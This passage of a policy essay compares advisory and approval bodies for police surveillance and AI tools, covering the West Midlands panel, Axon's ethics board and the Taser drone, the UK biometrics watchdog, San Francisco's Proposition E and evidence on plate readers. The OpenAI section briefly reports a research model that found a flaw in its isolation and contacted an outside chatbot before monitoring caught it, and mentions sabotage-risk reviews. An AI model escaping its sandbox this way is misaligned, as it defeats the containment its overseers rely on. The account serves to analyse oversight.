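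The study's proposed remedies are mostly administrative. The force should keep a public record of each recommendation and its effect, agree in advance when a live project will return to the committee, and let the lab hear the committee's reasons in person. None of this requires a veto. A force could publish one line for each recommendation, stating whether it accepted the advice and why. The committee had worked for five years without such a record, which seriously weakens the case for it because its supporters have to rely on participants' memories.

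### The phone assistant, the stalking model and Copilot

Oswald and colleagues had also asked for an annual report. The West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes several tools the panel had reviewed. The most prominent is Andi-Esra, an AI chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police's non-emergency number. Members worried that callers would think they were talking to a person, and the force now tells callers that they are not. Members also asked what would happen if a caller had trouble with the language or should have dialled 999, the emergency number. The developers redesigned the system so that callers could bypass the bot and reach a human.

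These are good changes, and an approval vote might not have produced them. The panel also says the chatbot helped the force become one of the best in the country at answering calls, but it gives no figures that separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra staff or other reforms.

The panel was more cautious about the stalking model, which estimates the probability that someone with a history of stalking or harassment, as perpetrator or victim, will commit or suffer high-harm crime. Members saw the value of finding those people early, but they feared that the model would produce many false alarms and miss many cases, and thought the public might regard it as predictive policing. They asked the lab to develop it further and bring it back. A board with a veto could have made the same request, but the panel could not prevent the force from using the model in the meantime.

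One tool searches video footage for objects. The panel suggested that police use it only for serious crimes, to avoid creating a "surveillance state". The panel says its concerns "later contributed to the policy of use", but the annual report doesn't make clear whether the force adopted the limit or only wrote something about privacy. The 2024 study had identified the same gap.

The panel had also revised its terms of reference to strengthen its independence and tie it more formally to the commissioner's office. Those aims conflict somewhat. One of the panel's new members was the office's chief executive, Jonathan Jardine, whose presence may well help the advice reach decision-makers but doesn't make the panel look more independent.

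A ban on football supporters in October 2025 exposed a different limit. A safety group led by Birmingham's council barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a game at Aston Villa, relying on evidence from West Midlands Police. The evidence cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force had not used AI, but in January 2026 he wrote to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. He retired that month, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. The false match was one of several errors in the police's case, so Copilot was not the sole cause of the ban.

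The Ethics Panel's annual report for 2024/25 listed large language models, the technology behind Copilot, among the subjects the panel had examined, but did not mention Copilot by name. Thorough advice beforehand might have led to a rule that officers must check the assistant's answers, but neither that advice nor a council's approval of the software could have made an officer follow the rule. The panel also depends on the force to bring projects to it, and an officer who types a question into an office assistant has little reason to think of that as a project.

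### The planned national watchdog

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework*, which opened in December 2025, proposed a single national regulator to oversee how police use facial recognition and other biometrics (measurements of the body, such as faces, voices and irises, that can identify a person). The regulator would set standards, investigate misuse and enforce compliance. A government answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page said the regulator might also assess scientific validity through its standards and issue codes of practice.

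The government published its decision on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new watchdog will advise on standards, scrutinise what police do, and make recommendations to ministers about new technologies and risks. The government will consult it on a legal code of practice that all forces must follow. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog can pursue enforcement action, which in extreme cases could lead to a court injunction against using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes these as powers "to monitor compliance and enforce standards". The watchdog will also take over and expand the work of existing oversight offices.

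The announcement mentions no power to approve or refuse a tool before police start using it. The watchdog "could potentially stop forces" from using a technology, but only if a force failed to comply and a judge then granted an injunction. On this description, a force that followed the rules could adopt a tool the watchdog considered a bad idea. The watchdog would therefore have less control over first use than a US city council, but it would have a route to enforcement, unlike the West Midlands panel.

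Other safeguards may narrow the gap. The government wants rigorous independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender or race. It also wants a law limiting facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. Testing could amount to a veto if a tool had to pass before use and an independent body set the pass mark. The Home Office's announcement is unclear about who would make that judgment.

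William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees this field, raised the same question. During the consultation, he had argued against relying on voluntary standards to protect human rights (*BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*). In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, dated 17 November 2026, he welcomed the promised compliance powers and called the plan an important step, but complained that it lacked detail in key areas. Among other things, he asked who would "determine the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications" and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

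Some people close to the advisory model also want more than advice. PROBabLE Futures, a Northumbria University research project that Oswald leads, called for a permanent public advisory function inside the regulator. Its *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026) also recommended making specified activities an offence unless police met the legal requirements. The project was concerned that the government had announced an expansion of facial recognition while still asking the public how to regulate it. Advice given after ministers have decided loses the advantage of being early. By November, the Home Office was presenting its new safeguards alongside an £11 million investment to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.

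Others don't accept that most of these tools need better advice. The civil liberties group Statewatch called for a ban on facial recognition in most cases, and strict statutory oversight of the rest, in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*. The government has not accepted that. It still has to put its proposals into a Police Reform Bill, and Webster is waiting for the bill to see what powers the watchdog would have.

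## The case for boards and reviewers chosen by the company

Supporters of company boards want experts to review a product once, at the company, while it is still an idea. Otherwise, each city using the same police body camera would have to ask the company much the same questions, such as whether facial recognition works on it. In 2019 Axon Enterprise, which later sold Anchorage its crime centre, supplied 47 of the 69 largest US police agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. If Axon leaves a feature out, no police force can buy it from Axon, including the many forces in places with no surveillance ordinance.

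Experts can also see more from inside the company. West Midlands Police builds its own models, but when a force buys a finished product, the people who chose the training data work for the vendor, and the force may be unable to answer a council's questions. Outsiders may not even know that a frontier model exists.

The drawback is that the company picks the reviewers, usually pays them and can ignore them. Supporters can reply that a company that publicly sets up a board will face consequences for ignoring it. Axon's record is a fair test of that reply, because the company followed its board's advice in 2019 and defied it in 2022.

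### What Axon's board was allowed to see

Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, set up its board in 2018 to advise on AI products for police, "not to formally approve particular products". The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, including specialists in AI, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Axon chose the first members, and the existing members ratified later ones. Members each received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, though not everyone took the meeting fee. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed the board and received $20,000 from Axon. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board. He favours rules made by legislatures as part of his idea of "democratic policing".

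In return, the board got unusual access. Axon promised to consult it before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, to describe the data behind each model, and to list every input an algorithm used. The members wanted to see products before Axon began designing them, when changes were easy to make. They could question the engineers, and they reported that Axon had never refused them information.

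In exchange for this access, board members signed nondisclosure agreements covering products still in development, and if Axon dropped a product, they had to keep what they knew about it confidential. The public would therefore not see the board's most complete successes, the cases where it persuaded Axon to drop a product. A single review at the company also saves work only if the reviewers get to the product, and the board had too little time to look at everything. It received a short briefing on a new Taser, a new body camera and a new in-car camera system, but didn't deliberate on any of them.

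Many civil rights groups doubted the arrangement from the start. In April 2018 a coalition that included the ACLU and the NAACP told the board that live facial recognition on body cameras was unethical whatever the safeguards. It also wrote that the process would have "no legitimacy" unless it gave a central role to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined, some partly because of the nondisclosure agreements. The board regretted their absence and admitted it was less diverse than it should be.

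### The advice Axon took

Facial recognition took up more of the board's time than any other technology. The members concluded that face-matching software made too many mistakes when used on a moving body camera, often in bad light, and that it made more of them with women, young people and people of colour. In June 2019 they advised that police should not use facial recognition on body cameras at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, ethnicities and genders. They asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, either for cameras or for its online evidence store.

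Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, made a narrower commitment that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", in a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. This left the company free to continue its research and to sell such products later. The board had left some room for both, since it urged Axon to invest in more representative training data and planned to revisit the question as the technology improved.

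Even so, this is the best result on record for company boards. The dominant US supplier of body cameras kept facial recognition off them for about six years in every city it served, whereas a city council can ban the technology only in its own city. Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* credited the company with acting on the advice.

Axon probably gave up little by agreeing, though, because face matching on its cameras did not yet work well. The board itself pointed out that a camera's battery could not support continuous face scanning through an officer's shift, and Axon told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product. There is stronger evidence of the board's influence in a case its members described later, when Axon withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media.

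### The Taser drone

In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use one only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against even this limited trial. The minority had a reasonable case, since a Taser is less likely to kill someone than a bullet. The majority knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so the board also set out the controls a responsible trial would need, and it began writing a public report.

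On 2 June, a few weeks after the vote, Axon announced a different and much larger plan. It wanted to stop mass shootings by stationing Taser drones in schools and other public places and surrounding those places with cameras streaming live video. Gunmen had killed people at a supermarket in Buffalo and a school in Uvalde, Texas, the month before. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back, but Smith rejected their objections and told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports.

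Nine members resigned on 6 June. In their letter, published by the Policing Project as *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accept that the board was "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected its advice before. They complain that the company had now broken its promise to consult them. An advisory board has to expect that some of its advice will be rejected, but Axon had announced a product that the board never had a chance to review. Nine members signed the letter, although a later Associated Press story counted eight resignations. Reports differ on whether the board had twelve or thirteen members at the time.

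Axon paused the project that week. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes the company as saying it had meant to start a conversation. Smith thought it unfortunate that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman answered in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon could not have built such a drone for a couple of years, so it had no reason to bypass the board.

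Ignoring its board did hurt the company, as supporters of the model would predict. But the board's vote against the drone had not stopped it. Public criticism, which the resignations made much worse, seems to have done so. Members can resign only once, and by leaving, the nine also gave up the access that made the board worth having. In 2023, The Markup reported that Axon had since bought a military drone maker. The purchase doesn't mean that Axon had revived the school drones, but the people who had studied its plans most closely were no longer on the board to ask about it.

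### Facial recognition returns in Edmonton

Axon now has a newer body, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025 the company began testing facial recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the council, wording that leaves unclear whether the council approved. He described the trial as early research and "not a launch". He also wrote that Axon had never stopped working on the technology, and that it could learn lessons from testing abroad and later apply them in the United States.

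Up to 50 officers began wearing the cameras on 3 December, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). According to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, the software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as violent, armed, likely to escape or otherwise high-risk, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants. Officers on patrol did not learn of any match, because police reviewed the results later at the station. That removed one danger the 2019 board had identified, that a false match would lead an officer to expect violence from an innocent person. The danger would return if police began sending officers live warnings, which they described as a possible future use.

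Smith says the software has become much more accurate, and that Axon tunes it to err toward missing a wanted person rather than identifying the wrong one. But the old board's 2019 conditions also included equal performance across races. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Friedman said the company should publish its evaluations and that the decision was "certainly not" one for vendors. Without those evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether the technology has met the board's conditions or Axon has dropped them.

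Axon did not make the face-matching model, and at first it declined to name the supplier. CBC News later obtained documents identifying it as the Israeli company Corsight AI, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). This weakens the argument for having a tool reviewed once, by a board at the company that makes it. A board at Axon might have full access to the camera and still depend on another company for facts about the face-matching model, the most important part.

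Several public bodies had some role in the Edmonton trial, but none clearly approved it before it began. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on 2 December, the day they announced the trial. The police said they didn't need her approval for a trial. McLeod replied that the law has "no exception" for pilots, as Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports. She was still reviewing the project in April 2026, while the Edmonton Police Commission said it had no objections. That month Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, in the lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

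Axon's rival Motorola Solutions says it could add the same feature but has chosen not to use it to identify people proactively. A company's board binds that company at most, so Axon's council could do nothing if Motorola changed its mind. Once either company starts selling the feature, the other will find it harder to hold back.

### OpenAI's release reviews

Frontier AI companies have built more elaborate versions of this kind of review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before it moves the model to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the paper.

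A review that began at public release would miss OpenAI's earlier testing and internal use of a model. During research the model runs in an isolated environment. Before employees can use it for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as its developers intend and how easily they can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing security limits. Others replay records from Codex, the company's programming tool, to see what the model tends to do. OpenAI also adds filters to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Once in internal use, the model can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk.

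Public release requires more safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards and a published report on the results. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds outside testers. It also revisits warnings from internal use, so employees' experience with the model can count against releasing it.

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after about two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. No city council or outside panel could have reacted so quickly. But OpenAI's managers agreed that something had gone wrong, so we can't learn from it what happens when reviewers want to stop and managers don't.

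That depends partly on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions and is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee could, with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On paper, this gives it a veto that Axon's board never had. The committee's members presumably answer to the Foundation's other directors, who could replace them. A separate Safety Advisory Group of staff may also check decisions at each stage.

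OpenAI's directors have overruled management before. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in a dispute that went beyond any single release. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The board had full legal authority to remove him but could not keep him out. A committee that only delayed a product would provoke less anger, but it would face the same employees and investors.

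The company also largely decides what its reviewers will accept as proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". Until someone settles the standard, a committee that wants to refuse a model will have trouble showing which rule the model failed.

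### Reviewers with access but no veto

Companies also bring in outside organisations. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Axon's board had some similar rules, but these assessors also have their own organisations to return to, which should make it easier for them to criticise OpenAI.

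METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but had reservations about the argument.

Because of that agreement, Anthropic never had to choose between following its reviewer's judgment and continuing to use its models. If METR had judged the risk to be high, it could have published that view, much as members of Axon's ethics board published their resignation letter. But Anthropic would still have decided whether to keep using the models, unless a government stepped in.

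## Two objections: review legitimises surveillance, and review delays useful tools

Some activists want police to lose surveillance tools altogether and think that formal review only makes the tools harder to get rid of. Many police officers, mayors and residents worry that review will delay useful tools while crimes go unsolved. Both groups are mostly criticising the American surveillance ordinances, under which boards advise and elected councils decide.

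### "Surveillance bureaucracy"

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is a volunteer group from Skid Row, a poor district of Los Angeles, that wants a world without police. In *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020), the coalition calls the ordinances "surveillance bureaucracy" and argues that they protect police from their critics. According to the coalition, police choose a tool and write the reports that describe it. People who object go to a hearing, where officials give more weight to those who support the police or are ready to compromise. After approval, police can tell anyone who complains that the community has already agreed.

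The coalition thinks an ordinance can leave opponents worse off than no ordinance, because police who never asked for permission can't claim to have it. It thinks strengthening review with public hearings and a binding vote "just deepens the same problem", since elected representatives tend to be least accountable to the people police watch most.

Hamid Khan, who founded the coalition, and Pete White, who runs a Los Angeles housing rights group, also deny that majority approval can make surveillance acceptable. In *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*, they point out that most white Americans once approved of racial segregation. Better hearings could not answer this objection. But some residents of heavily policed areas want the cameras, and Khan and White don't explain why those residents should have no say.

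Critics of review have a stronger point about who gets heard. More than 98 per cent of the people who commented on a proposed facial recognition system for the Los Angeles police opposed it, they report, and the department adopted it anyway. Los Angeles had no surveillance ordinance, so the case shows how little a right to comment achieves without a council vote. Seattle had an ordinance, but an average of only nine members of the public commented on each technology, according to Southerland. About 11 per cent of the commenters were Black, which is more than the Black share of the city's population but amounts to only about one person per technology. The city concluded that it had failed to reach the communities most exposed to surveillance.

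The coalition also objects to how the ACLU wrote its model law. In 2015 the coalition obtained emails in which the ACLU's local director of police practices sent a draft to a Los Angeles deputy police chief and asked whether he had any concerns. Consulting the police can be legitimate, since they would have to carry out the law. But the coalition says the ACLU asked grassroots groups only to endorse the finished text, which would fit poorly with the law's aim of community control. In 2017 the coalition and its allies forced the ACLU and its partners to withdraw a proposed Los Angeles ordinance. They then fought a California bill that would have spread such laws across the state, and the bill failed.

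### Does approval make a tool harder to remove?

The approval record gives the coalition some support. By September 2021 Seattle's council had not rejected any tool it had reviewed. In Berkeley, the police oversight board, which could only advise the council, approved all four tools that came before it: body cameras, plate readers, GPS trackers and a vehicle-mounted street camera. The city's report justified the trackers by their effectiveness in "apprehending bike thieves" but gave no figures. Southerland found little public record of objections from the board.

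A high approval rate doesn't prove the objection, though, because the coalition claims that an ordinance makes police more likely to keep their tools. Police in cities without an ordinance also keep most of their tools. Neither the coalition nor Southerland compares how often police drop a tool in similar cities with and without review.

The coalition prefers bans and direct organising. It takes credit for ending three Los Angeles police programmes, including LASER in 2019 and the crime-forecasting software PredPol in April 2020. Most ordinances have achieved less, and Los Angeles had no ordinance at the time. However, the police chief said he dropped PredPol because of budget cuts during the pandemic. The coalition's years of campaigning may well have made the software easier to cut, but its influence is as hard to measure as an ordinance's when police withdraw a proposal.

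### Turning the hearings against the tools

Southerland accepts much of the coalition's criticism, and his own research found little evidence that the ordinances had stopped tools, apart from outright bans. But the laws already exist, and he thinks opponents would be foolish not to use them.

He replies that review gives opponents documents to read, a date to organise around and officials to pressure. The annual report lets them reopen a decision they lost, and the cost figures help them argue that the city should spend the money elsewhere. In Seattle, one of his examples, people discovered that officers had used facial recognition, and the council later banned it. On this view, opponents can lose nine votes on individual tools and still gain enough support to win a ban.

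Southerland's model for this is San Diego, where a coalition spent two years fighting a $30 million, ten-year plan to put cameras on thousands of streetlights. The organisers wrote an ordinance that fiscal conservatives could support because it might save money, and liberals because it required deliberation. More radical groups wanted it because they could not organise against tools they had never heard of. The example shows that opponents of surveillance can win an ordinance, but because the movement came first and produced the law, it does not quite show that an ordinance helps them build opposition. The organisers warned that without "vigilant organizing" a board might rubber-stamp what police wanted.

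Southerland also suggests strengthening the laws with a presumption against surveillance tools, paid staff for the boards, and possibly a board veto over council decisions. Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, could do part of the review because they already see how police use the tools against their clients. These changes would make approval less automatic, but a council would have to vote to give up some of its own power.

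His reply therefore works best in cities that already have an organised opposition with time to read hundreds of pages. Seattle's approved policy for patrol-car plate readers ran to 353 pages. Where few people turn up, police get approval and opponents gain very little, as the coalition predicted.

### What review cost San Diego

San Diego is also a good case for examining the objection that review delays useful tools. Its 2022 ordinance requires the Privacy Advisory Board to review surveillance technology and the city council to approve it. The board only makes recommendations, although Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) describes both bodies as approving the tools. The police union said the law would burden officers with "red tape" and "personnel costs", according to KPBS (2022).

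San Diego had already tried to estimate those costs. *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022), from the city's Office of the Independent Budget Analyst, started from a rough list of about 400 technologies that departments thought the law might cover. More than half belonged to the police, and another 50 to 60 to the City Attorney's Office. Most other departments had fewer than ten and could probably manage without new staff. The analysts thought the police and the City Attorney's Office might each ask for one or two extra posts at $100,000 to $150,000 per post, or at most $600,000 a year in total. The city had already budgeted $162,000 for a programme manager.

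That is small compared with a streetlight project expected to cost about $3 million a year. But the analysts did not estimate the cost of lawsuits, outside consultants, or what the city would lose if the council refused a tool. They gave the example of a building whose security cameras failed to win approval, so the city had to hire guards instead. They wrote that such costs "could be significant" but that nobody could calculate them yet.

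The work then went much more slowly than the law's drafters had hoped. Each review took about six months and required nine community meetings, one in every council district, according to the mayor's office in Inside San Diego's *Why the City's Privacy Ordinance Needs Revisions*. City staff had found more than 300 existing technologies that needed review, because the law's definition was broad enough to include Google Maps, airport key cards and the 911 dispatch system. In July 2023 the board's chair, Ike Anyanetu, said the city had not fully reviewed any of the technologies, StateScoop reported. By December the council had approved only a handful, according to KPBS's *Gloria pushes for substantial changes to San Diego's surveillance technology rules* (2023).

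StateScoop also reported that a single review could take an agency hundreds of hours. At 200 hours each, 300 reviews would take 60,000 hours, or about thirty people working full time for a year, so the budget office's estimate of one or two extra posts looks very optimistic. Some residents called the process a waste because few people came to certain meetings, but residents evidently cared about some of the tools, though not about key cards. Video of one meeting on the police department's proposal for streetlight cameras and plate readers drew nearly 400 comments, more than 80 per cent of them opposed, according to GovTech.

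The mayor's office gave one example of serious harm. The police unit that investigates internet crimes against children receives about $1.5 million a year in grants for staff, training and equipment. The office said the ordinance was preventing the unit from getting its grant because some of the money buys software that the ordinance covers. The mayor was campaigning to change the ordinance, so his office had a reason to pick the most alarming case. Even so, a law meant to control mass surveillance of the public should not hold up the salaries of people investigating child abuse.

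The council gave departments three more years to get approval for their existing tools, and in 2024 it narrowed the law. But a city can reduce the burden without giving police a general exemption. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that San Francisco put a device that counts park visitors anonymously through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. San Jose sorts proposals by risk instead. Its privacy office can approve low-risk uses with little review, while high-risk uses need public meetings and go to the city council. San Jose had four full-time staff and one part-timer for this work, while San Francisco had one person. The auditors recommended a system like San Jose's, but San Francisco's supervisors rejected the advice, saying they treated every tool as risky for consistency.

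Delay can also favour the police, who may keep using existing tools while they wait for a vote. More than five years after San Francisco's ordinance passed, 31 such tools still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The complaint about delay is much stronger for new tools, and for cities like San Diego where police could lose an existing tool if the deadline passed.

### San Francisco lets police try first

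London Breed, then San Francisco's mayor, took the complaint to voters in March 2024. Her Proposition E passed with 54.09 per cent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. Breed argued that existing rules kept officers from using cameras and drones to stop car break-ins and shop theft. Matt Dorsey, a supervisor who backed the measure, said the city needed flexibility during "unprecedented police understaffing". The ACLU of Northern California and four police commissioners opposed it. The commissioners objected mainly to its looser rules on car chases.

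Proposition E lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the Board of Supervisors, and then keep using it until the supervisors vote. Under the 2019 ordinance, police had to wait for the supervisors' approval first. Proposition E also lets the police chief install public cameras without the supervisors' approval, and it exempts body cameras and drones used in vehicle pursuits. The supervisors can still refuse other new tools, but they now usually decide after police have been using them for a year or more.

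KQED's *San Francisco Police Deploy Drone Surveillance After 24-Year Break* reports that the department bought six drones that May for $35,000. According to EFF (2024), in its haste the department knowingly broke a separate state law on buying such equipment. By March 2026 it had acquired 98 drones, according to Xpress Magazine's *Surveillance City*. *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) reports that police sent drones out about 350 times in 2024, more than 1,100 times in the first eight months of 2025 and more than 3,500 times in the first five months of 2026. The monthly rate rose from about 140 in the 2025 period to about 700 in the 2026 period.

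This is evidence against the claim that review mainly helps police. If approval only gave police legitimacy, a mayor would have had little reason to campaign against it, and drone use might not have grown so fast once the rule was gone. The coalition could answer that paperwork may annoy police without ever stopping them. Private money also played a part. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, gave $250,000 to Breed's committee for the measure and later donated $9.4 million to expand the centre where police monitor drone and camera feeds. Police did not need Proposition E to use plate readers, because the supervisors had unanimously approved a policy for them in 2021, three years before the city hired Flock to install 400.

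Voters seem content with the change. Police1's *Poll* reports that, two years later, 72 per cent of respondents supported police use of drones and live cameras in active investigations, and 25 per cent opposed it. That is a good answer to the claim that police forced the tools on the city. But the question was about active investigations, and respondents could support that use and still want limits on flights over protests.

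The supervisors will soon have to consider those limits. Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*, reports that the Police Commission, the civilian body that sets department policy, advanced new drone rules by 5–1 in October 2026. The Board of Supervisors still had to approve them. A month later, Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, described the new policy as more permissive and found vague and missing entries in the flight records. A trial period should give decision-makers better evidence than they had before, but police have flown thousands of missions and the supervisors have poor records to judge them by.

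### What a city loses by refusing a tool

Supporters of police technology say that delaying it harms people. When Oakland's council debated its plate readers in December 2025, council member Charlene Wang said immigrants wanted safety "not just from deportation — but from violence and crime". Southerland cites the law professor Bennett Capers, who argues that police solve too few crimes in the neighbourhoods that suffer most from crime, and that surveillance technology could help. If that is right, a board of volunteers with secure jobs and secure homes may underestimate how much a refusal harms other people.

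Oakland's police cited a 42 per cent fall in vehicle theft from 2024 to 2025, according to Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). If the licence plate readers caused even a quarter of that fall, giving them up would be a real loss, especially for people who need a car to get to work and can't afford another.

But we can't tell from the figure how much of the fall the readers caused. When San Francisco's police credited their own technology with a 30 per cent drop, Matthew Guariglia of EFF pointed out to Xpress Magazine that crime was falling across the country. Cities also tend to buy equipment after an unusually bad year, which is often followed by a better one whatever the police do. Oakland may have changed its patrols or its car theft investigations at the same time. We need to compare Oakland with and without the readers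 in the same year, but the figure only compares the city before and after it got them.

Controlled studies of plate readers have found smaller benefits. Lum and colleagues (2011), in *License plate reader (LPR) police patrols in crime hot spots*, randomly assigned high-crime areas in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions to patrols with readers or to a control group. They found no measurable reduction in crime. Taylor, Koper and Woods (2012), in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, randomly assigned stretches of road in Mesa to patrols with readers, patrols that checked plates by hand, or normal policing. Officers with readers checked roughly eight to ten times as many plates and caught more car thieves, but only the patrols that checked by hand seemed to reduce car theft, and only briefly.

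Both trials tested readers that were mounted on patrol cars and used for short periods. Oakland's fixed cameras run all day, which might deter more thieves or solve more cases, so the trials don't refute Oakland's police. But they do show that a tool can produce more arrests without a visible effect on the amount of crime.

In 2021 Oakland's own commission examined the cases in which police had used an earlier set of plate readers and found only one where the technology had been instrumental in solving the crime, according to Southerland. It also found that police made most of their searches within 48 hours of recording a plate, although they kept the records for two years. The review was small and had no control group, but it is useful for a council that wants to attach conditions. Deleting records after a month would probably hinder detectives far less than losing the cameras.

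The evidence on gunshot detectors is less favourable still. *Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties* (Doucette and colleagues, 2021) compared 68 large metropolitan counties between 1999 and 2016 and found that the leading brand of detector had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Detectors usually cover only part of a county, so a county-wide average could hide a local benefit. But Eric Piza and colleagues also found no reduction in shootings when they compared streets covered by detectors in Kansas City, Missouri, with similar streets elsewhere in the city. Police did collect more bullet casings and other ballistic evidence, which may help detectives.

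Gunshot detectors can make other police work worse. Chicago introduced them in one police district after another, so the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares could compare districts that had them with districts still waiting. Officers in districts with detectors arrived nearly two minutes later at the most urgent 911 calls, apparently because they were busy answering gunshot alerts. Refusing such a tool might save an understaffed force time.

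Accuracy is a separate question, and few cities besides San Jose publish enough data to answer it. Of the 270 alerts from San Jose's gunshot detectors in 2023, police classed 64 per cent as real gunshots and 19 per cent as false alarms, according to figures reproduced by the San Francisco Controller's Office. The rest were duplicates or remained unexplained. The share of real gunshots rose from 47 per cent in the period to early July to 79 per cent afterwards, so a council that judged the system in June would have seen much worse results than one that waited until December. San Francisco's police reported only the number of alerts. In *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board similarly criticised the police for "limited and inconsistent" measures of whether their tools worked.

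### A trial that could settle the question

A better test would begin before the cameras go up. A city that plans to install plate readers over two years could draw lots to decide which areas get them first. Researchers would then compare car thefts, solved cases and wrongful stops in the early and late areas. They would also have to check whether thieves had moved a few streets away. Because the city can't install everything at once, choosing the order by lot would delay the project very little.

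This design works less well for plate readers than for gunshot detectors because stolen cars cross neighbourhood boundaries. A camera in one area could help recover a car stolen in another, and the comparison would then understate the benefit. Researchers could instead compare several similar cities, again drawing lots to decide the order in which they start. They could also study detective work separately by randomly choosing which minor theft cases get a plate search in the first two weeks, then comparing how many cases police solve in each group. Police could exempt violent crimes and any case where someone was in danger.

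The trial would need to be large, because ordinary variation in crime can easily hide a 5 per cent fall in car theft. Researchers should also publish in advance which results they will count, so that nobody can pick out the one neighbourhood where theft fell by 42 per cent. An advisory board can recommend the trial, and a council with approval power can make it a condition of the contract.

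## Does the final say change the outcome? Oakland and San Diego

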